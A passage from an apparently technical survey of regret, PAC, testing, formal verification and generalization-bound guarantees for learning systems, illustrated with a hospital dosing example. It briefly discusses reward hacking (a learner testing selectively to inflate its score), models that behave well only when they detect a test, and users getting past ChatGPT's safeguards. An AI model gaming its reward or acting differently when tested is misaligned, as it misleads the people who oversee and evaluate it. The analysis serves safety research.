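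Bayesian regret is an average over environments, so it can be low even when the regret in some environments is very high. Suppose that a learner has a regret of 100 in 99% of hospitals and 10,000 in the other 1%. Its Bayesian regret is 199, about a fiftieth of its regret in the rare hospitals.

A worst-case bound also limits the Bayesian regret for any prior over the same environments, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. A bound on Bayesian regret limits the regret in each environment too, but only weakly. If an environment has prior probability w, its regret is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. For the rare hospitals, this limit is 19,900. If the prior gave an environment zero probability, the Bayesian bound puts no limit on the regret there.

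### Counting bad steps

PAC guarantees also exist for reinforcement learning, in two versions that each hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the first, the learner reaches an average reward within ε of the optimum after a limited number of steps. In the second, however long the learner runs, it spends at most m steps following a policy that is more than ε worse than the best one from the current state.

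A limit on the number of bad steps and a no-regret guarantee rule out different failures. A learner with at most m bad steps may be up to ε worse than optimal on every other step forever, so its total regret could grow in proportion to T. A no-regret learner cannot have a permanent shortfall like that, but it may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rarer. For example, mistakes that each add 1 to regret at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on add only about √T in total over T steps, but their number grows without limit.

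A PAC bound on the average reward can be turned into a regret bound, but the result may be poor. Jaksch and colleagues do this for two older algorithms, E³ and R-Max, which need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³ or more. So after T steps, their average shortfall is of order 1/T^(1/3) at best, and their total regret is of order T^(2/3) at best. When T is a million, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

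A count of bad steps compares the learner with the best policy available from its current state, whereas Jaksch and colleagues compare it with what an optimal policy would have earned along the optimal policy's own path. To show how much the two comparisons can differ, they describe a learner that values only immediate reward. It may never reach the states with the highest rewards, yet have zero regret when regret is measured along the learner's path. Similarly, a program that has brought a patient to a state in which no dose can help makes no further bad steps, because the best policy would do no better from there. Such states are the *traps* that make safe exploration difficult.

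### From a learner to a frozen rule

Regret describes a learner that keeps updating, but a regret bound can also lead to a guarantee for a fixed rule, through a method called *online-to-batch conversion*. The method runs a no-regret learner once through a set of independent examples from a distribution D, saves the rule x_t that the learner used in each round, and then combines the saved rules into one fixed rule.

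Let F(x) be the expected loss of rule x on a new example from D. The learner chose x_t using only the first t − 1 examples. Example t is independent of those, so it is a fair test of x_t:

E[ℓ_t(x_t), given the first t − 1 examples] = F(x_t).

This is the step that uses independence. It turns losses that the learner actually paid into expected losses on new cases. For a fixed comparator u, the expected loss in each round is F(u). Adding up the rounds and dividing by T gives

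average of F(x_1), …, F(x_T) ≤ F(u) + (regret bound)/T,

where the left-hand side is itself an average over the random examples.

The result is about the average of T rules, but the hospital needs only one. Orabona describes three ways to get it. If F is convex, as it is for Hedge, one can average the rules. With the 16 formulas, the hospital would average the probabilities Hedge gave each formula over the 10,000 patients, then use those fixed probabilities for every later patient. If F is not convex, as with a neural network, one can pick one of the T rules at random for each use, or test them all on fresh examples and keep the best.

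For the hospital, the frozen mixture's expected error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above that of the best formula. This bound is an average over possible samples of patients, and the gap for a particular sample can exceed it. Orabona's high-probability version adds 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T), which raises the bound to about 9 points for δ = 0.001. Choosing the formula with the fewest errors on the same 10,000 patients has a better guarantee here, about 4.6 points. In general, the two approaches need similar numbers of examples, up to logarithmic factors.

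The conversion shows that anyone with a no-regret learner for a problem also has an agnostic PAC learner for it, but the reverse is not true. Consider rules that answer yes to every number above some cut-off and no to every number below it. This class has a VC dimension of 1, so it is easy to learn from independent examples. But an adversary, unlike a source of independent examples, can always present the midpoint of the interval in which the cut-off could still lie, and toss a coin to decide the right answer. Any learner is wrong half the time on average, while some cut-off fits all the answers, so the expected regret is T/2.

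The conversion also fails if the frozen rule is used on data that no longer come from D. The fair-test equation concerns F, the expected loss under D, and the proof does not relate F to F′, the expected loss under the new distribution. The equation can fail during training too if the learner's choices influence which patient arrives next.

Suppose formula A gives the wrong dose to 30% of a hospital's patients, formula B to 40%, and the other 14 formulas to more. After 10,000 patients the population changes, and A is now wrong for 60% and B for 30%. A rule frozen before the change would mostly follow A, so it would give about 6,000 wrong doses over the next 10,000 patients and about 9,000 over all 20,000. Formula B alone would have given 7,000. If Hedge had kept running, with η set for 20,000 rounds, its expected total would have been at most about 7,170.

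However, Hedge would keep favouring formula A for roughly the first 3,300 patients after the change, because A enters the second period with about 1,000 fewer errors than B. Restarting Hedge at the moment of the change would avoid most of that delay, but somebody would have to notice the change. Jaksch and colleagues prove a regret bound for UCRL2 with restarts on a fixed schedule. The bound requires only a limit on the number of changes, but it grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

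## Guarantees about one trained model

Online-to-batch conversion derives a guarantee for a frozen rule from an analysis of the learner that produced it. Engineers can also study the rule directly by testing it on fresh inputs, proving that it behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs, or calculating a bound on its error from its training examples.

### Testing on fresh inputs

Suppose a model has an unknown failure rate p, and a tester runs it on n inputs drawn independently from the distribution it will be used on. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, that chance is below 5%. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 10,000, the upper bound is 0.03%.

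*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives the general version. If the model fails k of the n tests, the limit is the highest failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ. Ten failures in 10,000 tests give a limit of 0.17% with 95% confidence.

The number of weights doesn't appear in this calculation, so a huge language model needs no more tests than a dosing formula. Ruling out rarer failures takes more tests. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes three million tests without a failure. Even at a failure rate of 0.03%, the code-completion tool Cursor Tab would fail about 120,000 times a day.

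Engineers must also finalize the model before drawing the tests. If they try 1,000 versions on the same 10,000 inputs and keep one that passes every test, the union bound raises the limit from 0.03% to about 0.1%. If they repair each failure and rerun the same tests, the rule of three no longer applies.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The support for this is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without failing. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles. They add that such a conclusion could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

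They also argue that testing is inadequate when people are trying to make a system fail, because attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Proof over a whole set of inputs

In formal verification, the user specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample. One standard problem uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A user might require that a network never outputs "no action needed" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

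Verifiers commonly use the bounds on each layer's inputs to calculate bounds on its outputs. Many of the networks they handle use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a toy network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute ReLU(x) in one neuron and ReLU(−x) in another, and add the two. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5, so the verifier splits the input range at 0. In each half, one of the neurons always outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. Splitting the range and bounding each part separately is called *branch and bound*. Large networks can need many splits, and each split can double the number of cases.

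In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report what current verifiers can do. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, solved only 56 fewer.

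The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and some of the problems set for it allowed only a single pixel to change. Language models are usually *transformers*, which are harder to verify. The vision transformer benchmark used two networks with only about 70,000 weights each, which its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. Today's large language models have billions of weights or more.

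Even for small image classifiers, provable accuracy is well below measured accuracy. One network, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN could also prove that the classification stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For another 6.6%, the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps had a measured accuracy of about 57% and a provable accuracy of about 35%.

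Verifiers can be wrong. Many treat the network's calculations as exact, but the network runs on rounded numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases. Verifiers can also have software bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

The competition also included a language task, in which a network must recognise sentences such as "Am I talking to a robot?" A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then checks the network, which has about 4,000 weights, on a box of such lists drawn around several rewordings of one sentence. The proof covers every point in the box but not the language model, and a new rewording might fall outside the box.

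### Guaranteed safe AI

It is easy to state mathematically that a small change to an image should not change its label. It is much harder to state that a system should cause no harm, partly because harm depends on what happens after the system produces its output. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
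- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a network that adjusts warfarin doses, the world model might describe how patients' blood responds to each dose. The specification might require the chance of dangerously thin blood in the first month to be below 0.1%. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every kind of patient in the world model.

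Unlike a test, such a proof doesn't require future patients to resemble a sample. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test also could not be proved safe this way, because the proof covers the inputs it will receive in use. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the world model leaves out a new drug that interacts with warfarin, the proof does not apply to patients who take that drug. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. For warfarin, it could allow for a wider range of responses than doctors have seen, but a wider range makes it harder to prove that any useful dose is safe.

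*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its priorities but describes such world models as still challenging to build. It also lists the option of turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary program code, which people can then verify. This will not work for everything a network has learned, just as a physicist can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered but not for how she recognises her mother.

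### Bounds computed from the training data

A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on a model's error on new inputs, usually computed from its training examples. The model's error on those examples is misleadingly low because training selected it to do well on them. The PAC derivation for finite classes corrected for this by giving every rule an equal share of the failure probability δ. A *compression bound* gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions.

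Before seeing the data, someone chooses a code that describes each model in bits, in such a way that no description is the beginning of another. A model with a description of C bits gets the share δ · 2^(−C). With probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, every model in the code then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

This formula shows why bounds for deep networks were *vacuous* for so long. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 124 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 2 billion bits, so it would need about 690 million independent examples before the limit on its error fell below 100%. Bounds based on the magnitude of the weights can be far worse. For an image classifier with a test error of 5.8%, Bazinet and colleagues calculated a limit of about 4 × 10^21 percent.

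*PAC-Bayes* bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution over models. P is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, and Q is the distribution that results from training. The description length is replaced by the KL divergence, which measures how far Q departs from P:

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

If a network still works with random noise added to its weights, Q can be spread widely around the trained weights. This usually makes the KL divergence much smaller than if Q specified every weight precisely. The guarantee then applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, not to the original network.

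Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, describe how such bounds became useful. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for small networks by optimising Q. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained them for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 by compressing and fine-tuning the models. Both results apply to modified networks, and a good bound for a modified network does not necessarily imply a good bound for the original.

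Bazinet and colleagues close this gap by measuring how often the two networks disagree on fresh inputs, which don't need labels. The original can be wrong only where the modified network is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the sum of those two rates. For the image classifier with a test error of 5.8%, this gave a limit of 28.1% using PAC-Bayes and 35.1% using compression, both with 99% confidence. Their best limit, 17.4%, used a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the held-out rest. Testing the original directly on 10,000 labelled images would give a limit of about 6.4%.

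### Bounds for language models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, calculated a bound on the error of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, when it predicts the next *token*, or piece of text. The error is measured in bits, and random guessing among all the model's tokens scores 18.0. The bound is 13.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 12,400 equally likely tokens. The measured error was 6.4 bits, or about 86 tokens.

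The 6.4 bits are for a surrogate, in which a second network replaces the activity in one layer with an approximation built from a limited set of features. The bound adds a term for the difference between the surrogate and the original Gemma-2B, so it covers the original too. It uses 70,000 held-out sequences instead of the training data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that an ordinary test bound on the model's loss would be tighter, and on their figures it would be about 7 bits. They used the surrogate to connect the model's performance to the structure of its internal features.

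Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a method that trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Because that model was fixed in advance, their code only has to describe the changes that training made to it. The bound is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)),

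where m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each one. With their 456,285 mathematics problems and 64 answers each, a change that fits in 6,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Describing all 4 billion weights at 16 bits each would lower it by about 25,000 points.

To make the change small enough, they trained a "teacher" model in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of those to one of five values. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original Qwen model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy.

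These bounds cover the students but not the more accurate teachers, so they apply to a product only if the company deploys the student. They also require the problems users pose to come from the same distribution as the training problems. For a new distribution, Zhu and colleagues need fresh problems with checkable answers, and the bound becomes an ordinary test bound. The proof also assumes that the original model is independent of the training problems, an assumption that could fail if the model's earlier training included some of them.

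Bounds can also apply to the choice of a prompt. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) left Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searched for a prompt that would make it identify hate speech. They also used a language model to supply P, which gives short, natural prompts a higher probability. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", the bound limited the error to 46.8%, compared with a measured 11.2%. The bound covers the model as deployed with that prompt, but it is only slightly below the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

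Held-out testing usually gives a better figure for certifying a single model if there are enough fresh labelled examples. Computed bounds are more useful when there is too little data to set any aside, or when the aim is to explain why training worked.

### Inspecting a fixed model, updating a learner

Engineers have time to examine a fixed model. They can repeat a test, trace a failure to its cause, search for inputs that break the model, and return to an earlier version if a new one is worse. Each update makes some of this work out of date.

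The disagreement method can reduce the work of checking an update. Bazinet and colleagues used it on two language models that classify product reviews, after rounding the models' weights to 4 bits. Using only unlabelled reviews, they showed that the rounding raised the error by at most about 2 percentage points.

Frequent updates also require more confidence in each test. Cursor Tab's developers release about 5,000 versions a year. To be 95% confident that all of them meet the same limit, they would need nearly four times as many failure-free tests per version as for a single release, and fresh inputs for each version.

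A learner's advantage is that it can respond to changes that nobody tested for, as Hedge did in the example of the hospital whose patients changed. But the hospital could not use Hedge's bound to determine whether the program was safe for the next patient. A hospital could combine the two approaches by using a learner to produce new versions and testing each one before use, although the delay would weaken the learner's regret guarantee.

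| | PAC guarantee | Regret guarantee | Held-out testing | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object** | A procedure that turns a dataset into a rule | A learner that keeps updating | One trained model | One trained model, sometimes with a world model |
| **What is random** | The training examples | The learner's choices, the environment, or both | The test inputs | Usually nothing; a world model may include chance |
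| **Inputs covered** | New inputs from the same distribution, on average | The inputs that actually occur, in total | New inputs from the test distribution, on average | Every input in the stated set |
| **After distribution shift** | No guarantee without further assumptions | Hedge's bound still holds; the basic MDP bounds need an unchanging environment | No guarantee without new tests | The proof still holds for inputs in the set, if any world model remains accurate |
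| **After an update of the weights** | Holds again if the same procedure runs on a new independent sample | Still holds if the update follows the algorithm | Needs a new test or a disagreement check | Needs a new proof |

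## Whom the learner is compared with

A regret bound limits a difference. To get a limit on a learner's errors, one must also know how well its comparator does, because

learner's total loss = comparator's total loss + regret.

With 16 formulas and 10,000 patients, Hedge's regret is at most 118. Hedge therefore gives at most 3,118 wrong doses on average if the best formula is wrong for 30% of patients, and at most 6,118 if it is wrong for 60%. The comparator also determines which failures count as regret, which matters most when mistakes have lasting effects.

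### Larger classes of policies

The simplest comparator is one fixed action, such as a medium dose for everyone. Low regret against it promises little if no single dose suits most patients. A more demanding comparator is the best policy π in a class Π, where each policy can give different doses to different patients:

Regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min over π in Π of Σ ℓ_t(π(s_t)).

Here s_t is what the learner knows about patient t. If each policy assigns one of three doses to each of k groups of patients, the class has N = 3^k members, and Hedge's bound, √(T ln N / 2), grows with the square root of k. For 10,000 patients, the bound is 74 with one group, 741 with 100 groups and 2,344 with 1,000. Splitting the groups into smaller ones can only improve the best policy in the class, but the learner may fall further short of it.

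In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a program that repeatedly picked a prompt and a version of the weights for a language model that answers questions by writing database queries. When the program could change only the prompt, its regret against the best configuration available to it was lower than when it could change both. But it also produced more failures, because the stronger configurations were outside this smaller comparison class. If a class leaves out a policy that is better by 5 percentage points, the learner can lose 5 points per round indefinitely, and its regret will not include that loss.

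### Comparators that change over time

In the example of the hospital whose patients changed, formula B was the better fixed choice, with 7,000 wrong doses over both periods. Switching from formula A to B when the patients changed would have given 6,000. Hedge's limit was about 7,170 wrong doses, which is a regret of about 170 against B but about 1,170 against switching formulas.

*Dynamic regret* uses a sequence of comparators, u_1 to u_T, instead of a single one:

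Dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t).

Hedge can compete with such sequences if it treats each one as an expert. With 16 formulas, 20,000 patients and at most one switch, there are about 4.8 million sequences, and the bound is 392. With up to 100 switches, the bound is about 3,000. If the comparator can switch at every patient, the bound exceeds 20,000 and guarantees nothing. No other algorithm could guarantee low regret against that comparator either, because if a coin toss decides which of two doses is right for each patient, some sequence is right every time, but every learner is wrong half the time on average.

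When choices are numbers, such as a dose in milligrams, theorists usually measure change by the *path length* P_T, the total distance the comparator moves. The best possible worst-case rate is √((1 + P_T)T), as *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) reports. The lower bound comes from *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018), whose proof cuts the horizon into blocks and gives the learner a new problem in each. What the learner learned in one block doesn't help in the next, so splitting the horizon into ten blocks produces about √10 times as much regret as one long problem. A learner with low dynamic regret has kept up with a changing world, but this is possible only if the world changes slowly or rarely.

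### Replacing one's own actions

Suppose a program chooses doses for 10,000 patients. It gives 4,000 of them a low dose when they need a medium one, and correctly gives the other 6,000 a high dose. Giving everyone a high dose would also be wrong for 4,000 patients, so the program has zero regret against the best fixed dose. Yet it would have made no errors if it had given a medium dose each time it gave a low one.

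*Swap regret* counts errors of this kind. It compares the learner with the best systematic replacement φ of its own actions:

Swap regret = max over φ of Σ [ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(φ(x_t))].

In the example it is 4,000. Ordinary regret is the special case in which φ replaces every action with the same one.

With N actions there are N^N possible replacements, so the ln N in the regret bound becomes N ln N. The classic algorithm, by Blum and Mansour, has swap regret of order √(TN ln N), according to *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025). For 16 actions, that is four times the rate for ordinary regret. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) proves that no algorithm can do much better than √(TN) in the worst case once T is well above N.

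Avoiding swap regret is harder, but it protects the learner against manipulation. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that an opponent can exploit many ordinary no-regret learners by changing its behaviour over time. Let V be the most an opponent can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent cannot earn more than V per round in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if a learner can suffer swap regret R over T rounds, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more than VT.

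This protection may not extend to groups of learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on an online marketplace whose owner tries to exploit their pricing algorithms. Even if each seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may still be able to manipulate them jointly. The sellers can prevent this with coordinated algorithms, but those may need an infeasible amount of computation.

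### Judging the comparator on the learner's states or its own

All the comparators so far are scored on the same rounds as the learner. If the learner's actions affect later rounds, there are two ways to make the comparison, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a program treats one patient for 1,000 days, and each day's reward is 1 if the patient is healthy. On day 1 the program gives an overdose. The patient seems well that day, so the reward is still 1, but overnight a bleed causes permanent damage. From then on, even the best treatment yields a reward of only 0.2 a day. The program provides that treatment, as a doctor taking over the case would. If the doctor had treated the patient from the start, the patient would have stayed healthy.

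| | Day 1 | Each later day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 0.2 | 200.8 |
| Doctor, in the states the program reached | 1 | 0.2 | 200.8 |
| Doctor, in the states the doctor would have reached | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Let s_t be the patient's state on day t under the program, s′_t the state under the doctor's policy π, and a_t the program's action. On the first accounting,

Σ [r(s_t, π(s_t)) − r(s_t, a_t)] = 0.

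On the second,

Σ [r(s′_t, π(s′_t)) − r(s_t, a_t)] = 799.2.

Over T days, the first figure stays at zero while the second is 0.8(T − 1). Because the second grows linearly, the average regret it gives does not approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) splits the second kind of regret into two parts. *Action-based regret*, which is the same as the first kind, is how much worse the learner's actions were than the comparator's in the states the learner reached. *State-based regret* is the reward lost by being in worse states than the comparator would have reached, and it can be negative if the learner reaches better ones. In this example, action-based regret is 0 and state-based regret is 799.2.

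Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the name *policy regret* for the second accounting in online learning. They let the loss in round t depend on all the learner's actions so far, f_t(x_1, …, x_t). For a fixed action u, the two definitions are

Standard regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, u)

Policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(u, …, u).

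Standard regret evaluates u as if the learner had played it in every round but the world had still reacted to the learner's actual actions, which could never happen. A learner can also behave badly and still have low standard regret. Suppose that after a certain action, every choice in the next round incurs the maximum loss. A learner that repeats this action has almost no standard regret, because its actions also give every competitor the maximum loss.

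In some games, a player cannot have both low policy regret and low standard regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player earns ½ for repeating an action it has just played twice, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 whenever its last two actions differed. Over 1,000 rounds, a player that never changes its action earns about 500, which is the most any player can earn. Its policy regret is zero, but its standard regret is about 500, because a switch would have earned 1 in any single round. A player that alternates between two actions earns almost nothing, so its policy regret is high, but its standard regret is about zero. Both kinds of regret can be low if the opponent also runs a no-regret algorithm whose behaviour changes only gradually.

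### What a bound on policy regret requires

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment. Kim and colleagues prove that if one of two first actions causes permanent losses and the learner cannot tell which, its expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two possible environments. Positive results therefore assume that the effects of an action wear off.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari assume that the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Their method repeats each chosen action for a batch of rounds longer than m. Earlier choices can affect only the first m rounds of a batch, so the losses in the remaining rounds are the same as if the learner had always used that action. But longer batches give the learner fewer chances to learn, and regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. With three actions, a million rounds and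 m = 10, the main term of their bound is about 0.31 per round, compared with 0.005 for the corresponding bound on standard regret.

A learner with more information can achieve better rates. In *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, Xu (2026) considers a learner that knows a machine's dynamics and can therefore calculate the path the machine would have followed under each of N policies. The learner steers the machine towards a weighted average of these paths. Its regret is of order √(T ln N), provided that the paths stay within a fixed distance of one another and the cost of moving between them is bounded.

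Most deployed systems don't provide this information. Kim and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose operator changes its prompt or weights between tasks. Each new version inherits the files that earlier versions edited. To find out how a new version would have done from the start, the operator would have to rerun the whole history in a separate copy of the workspace, which is possible for code but not for a patient.

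### The optimal policy or a human

In reinforcement learning, the learner is usually compared with the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total reward in the true environment. Low regret against this policy means near-optimal performance only on the reward function that someone specified, even though it seems to be the strongest guarantee available.

Suppose a hospital rewards a program for the share of blood tests that fall in the target range, and lets the program decide when to test. The program can raise its score by testing only on days when the result is likely to be good. If the best honest treatment scores 0.80 and selective testing scores 0.95, a learner whose average regret falls below 0.15 must score higher than any honest treatment can. A no-regret theorem guarantees that average regret will eventually fall that low, so in this case a stronger guarantee makes the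 misbehaviour more certain.

If the comparator is a doctor instead, the learner can satisfy the bound without exploiting the reward. It may still exploit it, because a regret bound doesn't limit how much more reward the learner can get than its comparator. A learner with negative regret can therefore still do harm. The LASSO Bandit had negative regret against the doctors' rule because it got about 11 percentage points more doses right, but 0.7% of its doses were two categories off, compared with none of the rule's. If such an error is more than about 17 times as bad as an ordinary wrong dose, the LASSO Bandit did more harm than the doctors' rule.

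Comparing the learner with a human limits harm to roughly what the human would cause only if the measured loss includes that harm or the bound holds for every possible loss. Plaut and colleagues take the second approach. Their agent never observes a reward and learns only from a mentor's actions, so its behaviour cannot depend on which reward function is correct. Their bound covers any reward that depends on the state and action and lies between 0 and 1, even one that nobody knows how to write down.

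Hospitals also have records of what happens to patients whom doctors treat from the start, which is the comparator in the second accounting. The records may contain nothing about how doctors would cope with situations that only a program would create.

The disadvantage is that a learner can meet the bound by performing no better than the human. The doctors' rule is wrong for 46% of patients, so a program with no regret against it could be wrong that often forever. It may copy the human's faults too. For a learner that imitates a demonstrator, *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) proves a bound of the form

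learner's regret ≤ constant + (1 + 2γ) × demonstrator's regret,

where γ is a setting of the algorithm and a smaller γ makes the constant larger. If γ is 0.1, the constant is 100 and the demonstrator's regret is 500, the learner's regret can be as high as 700.

### Between the two

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) offers a compromise by assuming a human advisor who never enters a trap and who, in every state, has a probability above ε of taking an optimal action. With ten harmless treatments, an advisor who picks one at random meets this assumption for any ε below 0.1. The learner is still compared with the optimal policy, so it must end up far better than such an advisor.

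This brings back the problem of a faulty reward in another form. If the highest-scoring action is selective testing, an honest doctor never takes it, so the doctor fails the second condition and the theorem doesn't apply.

A learner can also have regret bounds against several comparators at once. In Hedge, the regret bound against a policy that starts with a share w of the total weight is ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8. Suppose the doctors' policy starts with half the weight, and a million formulas share the other half equally. Over 10,000 patients, with η = 0.0235, the learner gives on average at most 59 more wrong doses than the doctors and at most 647 more than the best formula. If the best formula gives 1,000 fewer wrong doses than the doctors, the learner therefore gives on average at least 353 fewer than the doctors. These bounds assume that the hospital learns the right dose each time and that no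 dose affects later patients.

Another approach is to admit only acceptable policies to the class. This works best when the class restricts what the learner can do, as well as what it is compared with. If doctors have approved all 16 formulas, every dose Hedge gives is one that an approved formula recommended for that patient, whatever the regret. In an environment with states, however, switching between acceptable policies may be unacceptable. For example, two drug regimens can each be safe alone but dangerous if a patient changes from one to the other. In simulations, Kim and colleagues found that switching less often reduced losses when a history of mixed policies was harmful, but increased them when mixing helped.

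Some research programmes choose comparators specifically for alignment. One argument for retraining a model throughout deployment relies on comparing the model with an aligned one in the same class. In later work, Kosoy evaluates regret using the user's own beliefs.

### When the class contains no acceptable policy

A no-regret theorem guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best policy in the class, even if every policy in the class is unacceptable. A hospital can check for this problem by measuring the error rate of each of its 16 formulas on recent patients. If the best formula is wrong for 60% of patients, the hospital has no reason to want low regret against it.

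A larger class may contain a better policy, but not if the necessary information is missing. Suppose half the patients carry a genetic variant that nobody can test for, and carriers need a low dose while the others need a high one. Every policy then gives the wrong dose to at least half the patients on average. Against a comparator with access to each patient's carrier status, any learner has an average regret of at least 0.5 per patient. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls this unavoidable part *irreducible regret*. More training cannot reduce it, but a test for the variant could.

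When the set of safe choices changes from round to round, there may be no single choice that is safe in every round. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) studies this problem in networks that must deliver data before it is out of date. Its algorithm still makes a safe choice in every round, and its dynamic regret against any sequence of safe choices grows in proportion to √T(1 + P_T). The safety comes from the constraint on each choice, while the regret bound only limits what the learner loses compared with other safe sequences.

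Designers can also add an acceptable policy to the comparison class, such as stopping and handing over to a person. The learner's loss is then at most the loss from handing over every time, plus regret. This helps if handing over is safe at any moment and the errors the learner makes before it learns to hand over are tolerable.

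## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of safe exploration

A *trap* is a state that permanently lowers the reward a learner can reach. If an environment may contain traps and learners get no warning of them, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.

### Two worlds that look the same

Kosoy shows that sublinear regret is impossible without further assumptions, using a pair of environments like this one. A program must choose between two drugs for a long-term patient. In World 1, drug A keeps the patient healthy, for a reward of 1 a day, while a single dose of drug B does permanent harm and makes the reward 0 forever after. In World 2, the drugs' effects are swapped.

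The program has no data when it makes its first choice, so it chooses A with the same probability, p, in both worlds. The best policy earns T over T days in either world. Therefore

expected regret in World 1 ≥ (1 − p)T

expected regret in World 2 ≥ pT.

These two lower bounds add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. Always choosing A works well only if World 1 is the real one, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of at least T/2 in both worlds.

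Waiting doesn't help if it gives no reward and no information. Until the program first uses a drug, it behaves the same way in both worlds, and whichever drug it then picks is harmful in one of them. So its expected rewards in the two worlds still add up to at most T.

A Bayesian learner could still act sensibly on its beliefs. If it gave World 1 a probability of 99%, it would choose A, with a Bayesian regret of 0.01T, which is small but still grows in proportion to T. Working out the best action can also be infeasible when there are many steps to plan. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that, with traps, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, including when there are only a few deterministic hypotheses. This means that nobody knows a fast method that works in general.

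### Agents that must try everything

A weaker goal is *asymptotic optimality*. An agent has this property if, in every environment it treats as possible, it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position:

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1,

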